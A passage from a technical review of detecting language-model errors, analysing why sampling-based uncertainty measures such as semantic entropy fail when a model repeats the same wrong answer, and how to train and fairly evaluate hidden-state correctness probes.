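| Not collapsed | Not collapsed | (1 − c)(1 − w) | A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

AUROC = 0.5cw + c(1 − w) + (1 − c)(1 − w)A.

The formula also holds for self-consistency if "collapsed" means that every sample matches the answer the user receives. It does not include the model's accuracy, because c is a share of the correct answers and w is a share of the wrong ones. AUROC in general is insensitive to the balance between two classes. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a report on prediction contests in genetics, lists this among AUROC's advantages.

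Rearranging the terms makes the sources of the score easier to see:

AUROC = 0.5 + (c − w)/2 + (1 − c)(1 − w)(A − 0.5).

The second term is positive when correct answers collapse more often than wrong ones. The third measures how well the detector ranks answers to questions on which the samples disagree. A detector can do well on both terms and still be unable to rank collapsed answers against each other.

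The formula also limits the score to 1 − w/2, which is reached when every correct answer collapses (c = 1). If half of the wrong answers are collapsed, a sampling-based detector therefore cannot score above 0.75, however well it handles the rest.

### A test on financial questions

Wang measured all four groups in three aligned checkpoints: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from FinQA, in which financial analysts wrote questions about excerpts from S&P 500 companies' filings, and TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. After filtering, about 6,100 FinQA questions and 1,138 TAT-QA questions remained. For each question, the model had to find one to three values in an excerpt, compute a result such as a change or a ratio, and end its written reasoning with a number. Wang used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so each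 question had a single answer, the one a user would receive.

A program graded that answer, accepting it if it was within 2% of the reference after being multiplied by 1, 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001 to allow for different units. If the reference is 0.125, for example, the program accepts 12.5, the same value in percent, but rejects −12.5 because rescaling doesn't change the sign. Between 58% and 61% of the correct FinQA answers passed only after rescaling. In nearly all of those cases, the question asked for a percentage or ratio and the reference was a decimal. A language model regraded 120 answers and agreed with 90% of the program's acceptances and 93% of its rejections. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are wrong.

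Wang then drew eight more answers to the same question and compared each with the greedy answer, using the same matching rule. The greedy answer counts as confident if all eight match it and as unsure otherwise. Numerical answers avoid most of the difficulty of grouping free text, because two differently worded solutions match if they end in the same number.

To save computation, Wang resampled every wrong answer to FinQA but only 1,500 of the correct ones, which were weighted to represent the rest. For Qwen3-8B, each resampled correct answer counts as about 2.8 correct answers. This weighting lowers the estimated share of the model's confident answers that are wrong from 45% to 23%.

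The table gives each group's share of all FinQA answers and compares the formula's result with the AUROC that Wang reports for self-consistency. It assumes A = 0.8.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 64% | 58% | 30% |
| Confident and wrong | 19% | 14% | 5% |
| Unsure and correct | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| Unsure and wrong | 11% | 18% | 35% |
| c | 0.914 | 0.853 | 0.500 |
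| w | 0.633 | 0.438 | 0.125 |
| AUROC from the formula | 0.650 | 0.733 | 0.819 |
| AUROC reported | 0.651 | 0.724 | 0.820 |

For Qwen3-8B, c = 64/(64 + 6) and w = 19/(19 + 11), so the three terms of the formula are 0.290, 0.335 and 0.025, which sum to 0.650. For Llama-3.1-8B, the terms are 0.031, 0.438 and 0.350.

For Qwen3-8B, raising A from 0.5 to 1 moves the total only from 0.64 to 0.66, because just 3% of the pairs consist of two unsure answers. The close match with the reported score therefore supports the formula. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change moves the total from 0.69 to 0.91, so the match there shows only that A must be near 0.8.

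Llama-3.1-8B is the least accurate of the three models, with 60% of its answers correct against 70% for Qwen3-8B, yet self-consistency works best on it because it seldom repeats a wrong answer. Agreement among its samples is therefore still a useful sign that an answer is correct. Over all the model's answers, self-consistency scores higher than Wang's correctness probe, at 0.820 against 0.764. But about 15% of the model's confident answers are wrong, and self-consistency cannot rank those below the correct ones.

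Qwen3-8B has the opposite pattern. Disagreement among its samples is a strong sign of error, since the answer is then wrong about two thirds of the time. But for 63% of the model's errors, all the samples agree. In 58% of all pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, the samples agree for both answers, so self-consistency can't tell which is wrong better than chance.

### Why w may grow as models improve

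Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors on questions where their samples disagreed, but the number of errors they repeated in every sample stayed about level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds, w rises with model size even as total errors fall. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and repeats 30 of them in every sample, so w = 0.3 and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.85. A larger model that makes the same 30 repeated errors and only 20 others has w = 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.70.

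High values of w also occur in commercial models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. The share of wrong answers that were collapsed ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts full of similar names and figures. At w = 0.99 the ceiling is 0.505, and semantic entropy scored 0.492 on GPT-5.4's summaries.

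Some of that collapse probably comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped answers, merging those whose embeddings were more similar than a set cutoff. When they instead used a graded measure of similarity, with no cutoff, the AUROC on the same summaries rose to 0.750. On amounts that GPT-5.4 read from handwritten cheques, it rose from 0.500 to 0.774. The graded measure can't distinguish between questions whose samples are all identical, so many of these samples must have differed in ways the cutoff hid. A one-digit error in an amount, for example, may barely change its embedding.

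### What other signals detect on collapsed questions

On collapsed questions, semantic entropy always scores 0.5, so a probe that scores 0.6 beats it. But that is easy to do, because several signals that need no probe also score better than chance.

Ma and colleagues designed one specifically for this case. A language model's last step produces a raw score, or logit, for every token. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, which discards their overall level. Logits of 20 and 15 for two tokens give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do logits of 10 and 5. Ma and colleagues argue that the level is informative because it tends to be higher on material that the model has learned well. Their score, semantic energy, averages the negative logits of the chosen tokens over each answer and then adds up the answers in the group:

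U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ.

Here n is the number of samples, Tᵢ is the length of answer i, and zᵢₜ is the logit of its token at position t. A higher U means more risk.

On the collapsed questions alone, semantic energy reached 66.7% for Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 62.1% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. About 44% of the collapsed answers in the first set and 25% in the second were wrong. Over all questions, semantic energy improved on semantic entropy by only 4.5 and 5.2 percentage points for the same model. The overall scores obscured both the failure of semantic entropy and most of the benefit of semantic energy.

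The logits are an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the usual training loss does not fix the size of the logits, so they behave like energies only because of how developers initialize and regularize the network. The method still needs several samples per question.

Token entropy needs only one answer. On the TruthfulQA questions that Liu classed as collapsed based on spelling overlap, it had an AUROC of 0.603, against 0.500 for semantic entropy. On the remaining questions, the two were nearly equal, at 0.587 and 0.572. With about 316 collapsed questions, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.67 around the 0.603. The correctness labels add further uncertainty because they came from a small Llama model and matched labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time.

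The formula helps explain why semantic entropy had an overall AUROC of only 0.548 on this benchmark. Given that 40% of questions were collapsed and about 55% of answers were correct, Liu's scores imply that roughly 42% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones were collapsed, so agreement was almost unrelated to correctness. TruthfulQA is harder for sampling than FinQA because it focuses on misconceptions.

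Liu also tested semantic entropy with the stricter entailment grouping and got scores of 0.501 to 0.512 with three sizes of entailment model. These scores are weaker evidence about collapse than they appear, because they cover a whole set of 200 questions, of which entailment classed only 6% to 9% as collapsed. With so few ties, a score near 0.5 means that disagreement between samples did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The intervals are also wide, at about 0.42 to 0.59. In a later run with another model and longer answers, entailment grouping scored 0.639 and spelling overlap 0.625, so the near-chance result does not apply to aligned models in general.

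Semantic energy's average gain of 13% on collapsed questions is in percentage points, a rise from 0.500 to 0.634. Liu reads it as a relative increase, to about 0.565, and therefore considers token entropy comparable to semantic energy on these questions. Scores based on logits can also rank collapsed questions differently, though Liu argues that they must all produce the same order. Suppose a model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5. The token's log-probability is the same whether one rival has the other half or fifty rivals share it equally, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.65 in the second. A fair test of a probe should therefore include more than one score based on logits.

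Wang compared four confidence measures: P(True), the average log-probability of all generated tokens, and the average and lowest log-probability within the final answer. On FinQA, the best measure scored 0.66 to 0.71 over all answers but only 0.55 to 0.62 over the confident ones. The table lists these results with the others.

| Signal | Questions | AUROC on collapsed questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
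| Semantic energy | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.667 (Qwen3-8B), 0.589 (ERNIE-21B-A3B) | Ma and colleagues |
| Semantic energy | TriviaQA | 0.621 (Qwen3-8B), 0.658 (ERNIE-21B-A3B) | Ma and colleagues |
| Token entropy | TruthfulQA | 0.603 | Liu |
| Best of four output-level signals | FinQA | 0.615 (Qwen3-8B), 0.624 (Gemma-2-9B), 0.550 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Wang |
| Best of four output-level signals | TAT-QA | 0.629 (Qwen3-8B), 0.593 (Gemma-2-9B), 0.587 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Wang |

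Wang also trained a classifier on all four signals together, using the same labels as the probe, which makes it a fairer comparison than any single signal. Among confident FinQA answers, the classifier scored 0.646 for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.749 over all answers but 0.540 over confident ones. That model's output probabilities seem to have been informative mainly where its samples also disagreed.

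Over all of TruthfulQA, Liu found that P(True) did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.427. The model tended to give its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its correct ones, and it rated 89.7% of its own answers as true.

Pawar and colleagues combined token entropy with the variation in average log-probability across samples. On questions where all samples agreed, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. A random score would give 50%, so the score was quite useful on some datasets and no better than chance on others.

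Another option is to compare the model's answers with those of other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) did this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using models of similar size from different developers. Their score is the average similarity among the model's own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and the others'. If one model answers Sydney ten times when asked for Australia's capital, while the others answer Canberra, the score is high and the answer is treated as suspect. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal disagreement, the score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

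Comparing answers across models works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated a wrong answer. The method cannot help with a misconception that all the models share, and it requires running several models. On TruthfulQA, it did only slightly better than self-agreement. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could also have contributed.

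### Choosing the questions for a fair comparison

To find out whether a detector works on collapsed questions, a tester has to select both the wrong and the correct answers by the same agreement rule. Tan and colleagues selected only the wrong ones. They kept errors for which 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all matched the greedy answer, and compared these with correct answers that had not passed the same test. In the formula this sets w = 1, which leaves

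AUROC = 0.5c.

Semantic entropy should then score below 0.5 whenever some correct answers are not collapsed, because it ranks each of those correct answers as riskier than every wrong answer. It scored below 0.5 in six of the eight tests, with scores as low as 0.363. The other two scores, 0.522 and 0.543, are possible if the ten samples used for semantic entropy were not among the 15 used to select the errors. A score below 0.5 in this design does not mean that agreement is misleading within the collapsed group.

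The same selection affects every other confidence score in the study. Average log-probability scored between 0.457 and 0.633, and P(True) between 0.529 and 0.750. Both were tested on separating wrong answers on which all the model's samples agreed from correct answers on which the samples may have differed. This task is realistic and difficult, but the results are not comparable with scores from a group in which the samples agree on every question.

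Requiring all samples to agree fixes the AUROC of self-consistency at 0.5. A looser rule, such as the six matches out of eight that Wang used as a check, admits more questions but also lets self-consistency distinguish between answers with six, seven and eight matches. With only a few samples per question, all of them may agree even when the model would occasionally answer differently.

Low-temperature sampling has a similar effect. Wang resampled at temperature 0.7 with nucleus sampling, keeping the top 80% of the probability and at most 20 tokens. If the software applies the temperature before the nucleus cutoff, as is usual, it always picks the more likely of two tokens once the model gives that token a probability above about 73%. Some of the confident answers would probably have varied at temperature 1. Self-consistency measured at temperature 1 could then score above 0.5 on the same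 group, so the failure Wang measured depends on the sampling settings as well as the models.

Raising the temperature does not reliably help. When Pawar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.2 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the single-cluster rate fell from 89% to 79%. The average AUROC of their classifiers, which combine sampling with token probabilities, rose from 0.634 to 0.706. On AmbigQA, the same change lowered the average AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461. To learn how a detector will perform in use, testers should sample at the settings planned for use and report them.

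A strict rule can leave too few errors to measure AUROC precisely. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a comparison of detectors on small models that run on personal devices, the models answered only 5 to 12 of 200 trivia questions correctly, so the 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. Having too few wrong answers widens the intervals in the same way. Wang's confident groups contained 1,137, 861 and 329 wrong answers on FinQA but only 74, 72 and 44 on TAT-QA.

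Wang estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the scores. Wang drew whole documents rather than single questions, because questions about the same filing are not independent, and scored both detectors in a comparison on the same draws, so that an unusually easy or hard set of questions affected them equally. The 95% intervals for the difference between two detectors were 0.05 to 0.10 wide on FinQA and 0.15 to 0.22 wide on TAT-QA, the smaller benchmark, where a true advantage of 0.05 could easily go undetected.

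## Training a probe and ruling out shortcuts

A correctness probe takes little compute to fit, but a logistic regression on thousands of hidden-state values will use any feature that predicts its training labels, even one unrelated to truth. Its score on collapsed questions therefore depends on how the tester labeled the training answers, which hidden states they stored, and what easier cues the data contained.

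### The label

Kossen and colleagues introduced the semantic entropy probe so users would not have to draw ten samples for every new question. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculated their semantic entropy. They then labeled each entropy "high" or "low", using the threshold that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the entropies and the mean of their group.

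Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 1.5 and 1.8. An entropy of 0.33 results when nine of ten samples agree. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.5 gives a total squared distance of 0.13, while one between 0 and 0.33 gives 1.21. The first total is smaller, so the first four questions get the label "low". This labeling doesn't require the correct answers.

That convenience is a problem for collapsed questions, because they all get the label "low" whether the answer is right or wrong. Ten samples that wrongly answer "Sydney" are labeled the same as ten that correctly answer "Paris". The probe therefore learns to treat a confident error like a correct answer, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this.

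Such a probe can still give collapsed questions different scores, because logistic regression estimates how often questions with similar hidden states have high entropy. Suppose any disagreement counts as high entropy, and the model gives its favorite answer a probability of 0.8 on one kind of question and 0.999 on another. All ten samples will agree on about 11% of questions of the first kind and 99% of the second. The probe therefore learns to give the first kind higher scores, even for questions where the samples agree. This helps to detect errors if the less dominant answers are more often wrong, but not where preference tuning has made right and wrong answers alike nearly certain.

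Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. They drew 32 answers per question, embedded each one, and trained a small "student" network to predict the distribution of those embeddings from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The "teacher" is the measured spread of the 32 embeddings. Like semantic entropy, it is zero whenever the model repeats one answer, right or wrong. The student's output varies smoothly with the hidden state, so it can assign different risks to questions where the measured spread is zero.

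On TriviaQA, the student had a higher AUROC than the teacher for four of seven models. It also had a higher area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged answers are wrong, for all seven. Phillips and colleagues think smoothing likely contributed, but the comparison covers all questions, so it doesn't show how well the student ranks those with zero spread. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the student had the higher AUROC for only one model. Phillips and colleagues also found that students that copied their teacher more faithfully predicted errors better. On questions with zero spread, however, a perfect copy would always output zero, so any advantage there depends on the copy being imperfect.

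Correctness labels do differ between collapsed questions. Phillips and colleagues also trained correctness probes and semantic entropy probes on the same hidden states. Averaged over the seven models, the correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.771 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on MMLU, compared with 0.759 and 0.628 for the semantic entropy probe. Kossen and colleagues likewise found little difference when they trained and tested on the same dataset, with average gaps between −2.0 and +2.8 percentage points. These averages include many questions on which samples disagree, where both labels are informative, so they understate how much the choice of label matters on collapsed questions.

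The probe has to be trained on correctness labels, but they don't guarantee that it learns more than disagreement. Because disagreement often accompanies errors, a probe trained on all answers can score well by predicting disagreement, which is what a semantic entropy probe does. To find out whether the probe learned anything else, the tester has to score it within the collapsed group, where the samples agree. The training set also needs enough confident errors for the probe to learn from.

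These labels require grading each answer. Kossen and colleagues had GPT-4 grade sentence-length answers, and Phillips and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge throughout. Random grading mistakes mostly weaken a probe. Systematic mistakes are worse because the probe can learn them. For example, if a grader favors long answers, the probe will learn to detect length.

### Token position and layer

The token position determines what information the probe can use. At the last token of the prompt, the probe can only predict whether the answer will be right, because the model hasn't written it yet. The probe can also use what the model wrote if it is applied at the last token of the answer. Kossen and colleagues tried both positions for predicting semantic entropy and found the earlier one only slightly worse.

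Probing the last prompt token should lose less information on collapsed questions than on others, because the prompt alone nearly determines what the answer will mean. This argument is weaker if the model writes a long chain of reasoning first, since the answer may depend on steps it has not yet taken.

Averaging hidden states over the whole answer avoids having to choose one token, but it mixes the word that determines correctness with words that don't. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the tokens of the exact answer carry more of the signal than other positions. Using those tokens requires a reliable way to locate the answer in the text.

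The best layer varies with the model and the task. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the highest scores on natural-language benchmarks at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and at layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of the network's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy was easiest to predict from late layers when answers were short, but often from intermediate layers when answers were full sentences. They suggest that late layers mostly encode the next token, which in a full sentence may be determined by grammar.

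Testers often try every layer and report the best one, which inflates the score if they choose it on the test set. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best layer will then score about 0.66 on average. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. It grows when the test set has fewer wrong answers, and confident errors can be scarce. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each test condition. When they tried other selection rules, their estimate of how much a change of writing style lowers the probe's score ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. Choosing the layer on held-out training questions avoids the inflation.

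### Regularization and folds

A hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 entries, and Kossen and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 2,000 answers. When the entries outnumber the answers, some set of weights will nearly always separate the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularization counters this by penalizing large weights. The usual L2 version minimizes

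Σ loss + (w·w) / (2C),

where the sum runs over the training answers and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Kossen and colleagues kept their software's default setting. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose C from four values between 0.001 and 1 by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest.

An even simpler probe has no fitted weights. Its direction w is the mean hidden state of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues compared it with logistic regression on medical exam questions rewritten in several styles, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the style changed, AUROC fell by an average of 0.075 for the simple probe and 0.095 for logistic regression. On clinical shorthand, the least familiar style, the simple probe scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression, which they attribute to logistic regression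 fitting the textbook style of its training data too closely. A small neural network gained only 0.037 over logistic regression, and in Aiersilan's tests the gain was never more than about 0.01. In these settings, more complex probes therefore improve detection little and can overfit more easily.

How the data is split into training and test sets matters more for collapsed questions than for others. Suppose a tester stores the hidden states of ten samples per question and randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing. Each question then has about eight samples in the training set and two in the test set. If a question is collapsed, all ten samples have the same label and probably similar hidden states, so the probe can score well by recognizing the question and repeating the label. Recognition helps less when a question has both right and wrong samples, so this leak is largest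 for collapsed questions, the group the test is about. Keeping all samples of a question on the same side of the split removes the leak.

Questions about the same document also belong in one fold, just as Wang kept them together when resampling. Mishra and colleagues similarly kept the two answers for each fact, one correct and one wrong, on the same side of the split and resampled them together when calculating confidence intervals.

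Aiersilan's split balanced right and wrong answers but did not group related items. One of the four benchmarks has 400 simple statements built from 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. One true and one false statement per fact would make only 156, so facts must recur. A random split then puts the same facts in both the training and test sets. The AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.00 on that benchmark may partly reflect recognition of facts from the training set.

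### The model's own answers and supplied text

In many probing studies, researchers give the model a question with an answer from a benchmark, store the hidden state and train a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Detecting false statements in text the model didn't write is a legitimate task, but success at it doesn't show that a probe can detect the model's own errors.

This difference is crucial for confident errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out that when a model reads a supplied false answer, its hidden states partly reflect whether the text fits what the model learned in training. The model would rarely write "The capital of France is Berlin," and a probe can learn to detect that mismatch. But if a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" fits what it learned and "Canberra" doesn't, so a probe that relies on mismatch would label Sydney correct and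 Canberra wrong.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on the data. They first reproduced SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the last token of a statement. Its original dataset filled templates with true and false values, which produced implausible statements such as one about zebras flying. On this dataset, the reproduced probe had an average accuracy of 0.83 with a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. When Servedio and colleagues chose false values that the model found likely, accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.77. When they trained and tested the probe on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy fell to 0.59. Roughly half of those answers were true.

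This last test excluded collapsed questions. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten samples, reasoning that the model must know something about a fact to recognize an error about it. A sampling-based detector would flag nearly all of these questions, so the test can't measure how well a probe works when samples agree. It does rule out help from the question itself, because each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, and a probe couldn't separate them using the question's difficulty.

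Aiersilan's results also come from supplied text, which makes the study's comparison with sampling misleading. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.00, and sampling-based detectors scored between 0.425 and 0.541. The probes were applied to the supplied answers, while the sampling-based detectors used only new answers drawn from the prompt. If "Paris" and "Berlin" are the true and false answers to one prompt, both get the same disagreement score, so the detectors can't rank one above the other. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when the model's own answers are graded. The near-chance scores result from this design and are not evidence about preference tuning or collapse.

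Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a more direct comparison on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and deliberately false answers. Their probe, DRIFT, reads how the hidden state changes between four upper layers. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on the benchmark's own answers and 0.62 on freely generated ones (see the table for the other results).

| Source | What the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servedio and colleagues | Template statements | Accuracy 0.83 |
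| Servedio and colleagues | Llama 2 7B's own TriviaQA answers, mixed questions only | Accuracy 0.59 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Supplied HaluEval answers | AUROC 0.96 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Freely generated HaluEval answers | AUROC 0.62 |
| Aiersilan | Supplied answers, four benchmarks | AUROC 0.90–1.00 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Supplied medical answers | AUROC 0.73–0.80 |
| Phillips and colleagues | The prompt, before the model's own TriviaQA answer | AUROC 0.77 |
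| Phillips and colleagues | The prompt, before the model's own MMLU answer | AUROC 0.68 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets, models and measures differ. But in both studies that tested the two kinds of text, scores were far lower on freely generated answers. A test on collapsed questions should use the model's own answers for both training and testing the probe.

### Question difficulty

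When a model's own answers to a question all agree, they are either all right or all wrong, so a tester cannot do what Servedio and colleagues did and compare right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe must compare answers to different questions, and it can use anything that differs between them, most obviously how hard each question is. Many models fail on obscure facts, and any capable model's hidden states probably reflect that a fact is obscure.

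Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Masked by Consensus*. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer questions from three factual and two mathematical datasets. For each model, they trained one probe on that model's hidden states at the last token of the question, and others on the hidden states of different models that had read the same question. All the probes predicted whether the first model's answer would be correct. If the first model's hidden states contain information that the question does not, the probe trained on them should predict better than the others.

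Over all questions, a model's own probe generally did not outperform the best outside probe. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the difference between the two ranged from −0.014 to +0.021 on factual questions, averaged over layers. Only Gemma-2-9B's own probe had a consistent advantage. On mathematics, outside probes did as well or better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models hid a real difference between a model's own probe and an outside probe. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so an outside probe could succeed by predicting the outside model's own errors. They therefore tested the unchanged probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. In the original comparison of three models, each model's own probe now had a statistically significant advantage on all three factual datasets.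 With Qwen3-32B included, the advantage ranged from zero to 0.034 and averaged about 0.02. It appeared from about layers 10 to 15 onward. A model's own probe still had no advantage on mathematics.

The advantage is small, and the scores are low. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the reported differences imply that its own probe had an average AUROC of about 0.75 over all questions but only 0.53 where the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues expected a drop because models tend to disagree on borderline questions. Keeping only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong also handicaps the outside probe, since any sign in the outside model's hidden states that it will succeed is now a sign that the other model will fail. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information about factual answers, but the gap may overstate how much.

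All these probes use hidden states from the question only, so the study leaves open whether hidden states during the answer contain more information. A probe that only detects difficulty can still be useful. If confident errors are more common on hard questions, it will rank collapsed answers better than chance. But a tester could then use another model's hidden states instead, which would also work for commercial models whose internals are inaccessible. Showing that a model's own hidden states separate its right answers from its confident errors requires a probe on those states to clearly outperform a probe on another model's.

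An experiment by Kossen and colleagues suggests a way to test a probe while keeping the question fixed. They gave a model TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and their semantic entropy probe's predictions also fell, although the probe was trained without such passages. A tester could do the same with confident errors by adding a passage that changes the model's answer from Sydney to Canberra, for example, and checking whether a correctness probe's score rises. Adding similar passages to questions the model already answers correctly would show how much of the change comes from the passage alone.

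### Topic, answer length and dataset artifacts

Topic is the same kind of cue. Ashuach and colleagues took the names and nouns from each question, put them in a sentence that only lists them, and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for that sentence. On TriviaQA, this recovered 75% of the original probe's advantage over chance. An original AUROC of 0.75, for example, would fall to about 0.69. The share was 74% on HotpotQA, 54% on Mintaka (another factual dataset) and 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was zero on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, presumably because the nouns in such a problem give little information about the calculation. Much of what a probe learns on factual questions may therefore be which subjects the model knows well.

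The type of task can be an even stronger cue. RAGTruth is a dataset of model responses to three tasks, which human annotators checked against source documents. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report that 86% of the texts Llama 2 7B wrote from structured data contained unsupported claims, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. They built a classifier that flags every response to the structured-data task and no others. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.714 for the semantic entropy probe, 0.704 for SAPLMA, and 0.746 for the best version of ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector based on the model's internals.

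A probe can easily use this shortcut, since a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states identified the structured-data task perfectly. The token-based version of ReDeEP scored 0.73 on all three tasks combined, but between 0.40 and 0.64 within single tasks. Pooling several datasets could similarly inflate scores on collapsed questions if confident errors are concentrated in one dataset. Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset and question type removes the cue.

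A probe for semantic entropy can also use question format as a shortcut. Kossen and colleagues' probes of Llama 2 7B scored very high on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even from early layers. They traced these scores to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions have little room to differ in meaning, so a probe can predict low entropy from the form of the question.

Answer length is harder to rule out because several measurements depend on it. Dubanowska and colleagues cite evidence that common uncertainty scores correlate with length and that this distorts evaluations. Grading can introduce the same bias. Ashuach and colleagues counted a factual answer as correct if it contained an accepted name anywhere, which gives longer answers more chances to be marked correct. Under this rule, "Sydney, not Canberra" would pass as an answer to a question about Australia's capital.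 The study's 32-token limit reduces the risk.

Length may also contribute to a result in Aiersilan's study. On HaluEval, the entropy of the attention weights in the first layer, which measures how widely the last token draws on earlier ones, had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant evidence when an answer is supported. But attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log n, so longer text alone can raise the score. A signal this strong in the first layer should be compared with answer length alone.

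Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such artifacts using 22 detection methods, 12 instruction-tuned models and six datasets. Their control was a score computed without the model, by counting how many distinctive words a false answer shares with the reference answer. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that near-perfect probe scores on such data reflect wording.

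The control requires the reference answer, which no detector has in practice, so a high score doesn't prove that an answer's wording alone reveals whether it is wrong. A classifier trained only on the words of the question and answer would test this more fairly. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 on freely generated answers is stronger evidence of an artifact.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth as freely generated. But both datasets come with existing answers and labels, so the 12 models apparently processed text that other models had written. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. The text control is at chance in the summary of the results but at 0.77 in the detailed results, so wording may explain part of this success as well. On RAGTruth, both probes were slightly below chance, at 0.46 and 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that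 every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on that dataset, but their results include a score of 0.78 for a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten samples.

### Transfer to other data

Testing a probe on questions unlike those in its training set can show whether it detects errors in general or depends on a shortcut that the new questions lack. Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. With Llama 2 7B, logistic regression scored 0.51 and SAPLMA scored 0.55. Even within RAGTruth, a logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others.

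Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on held-out medical exam questions. This fell by 0.03 on unfamiliar specialties, about 0.10 on other writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 on questions from two other exam collections. Putting questions from the collection with the larger drop into the original format did not help (0.559 after rewriting, 0.561 before). By elimination, they suspect the drop came from how that collection's wrong options were written. The model did not generate those options, so this cause would not affect a probe trained on a model's own answers.

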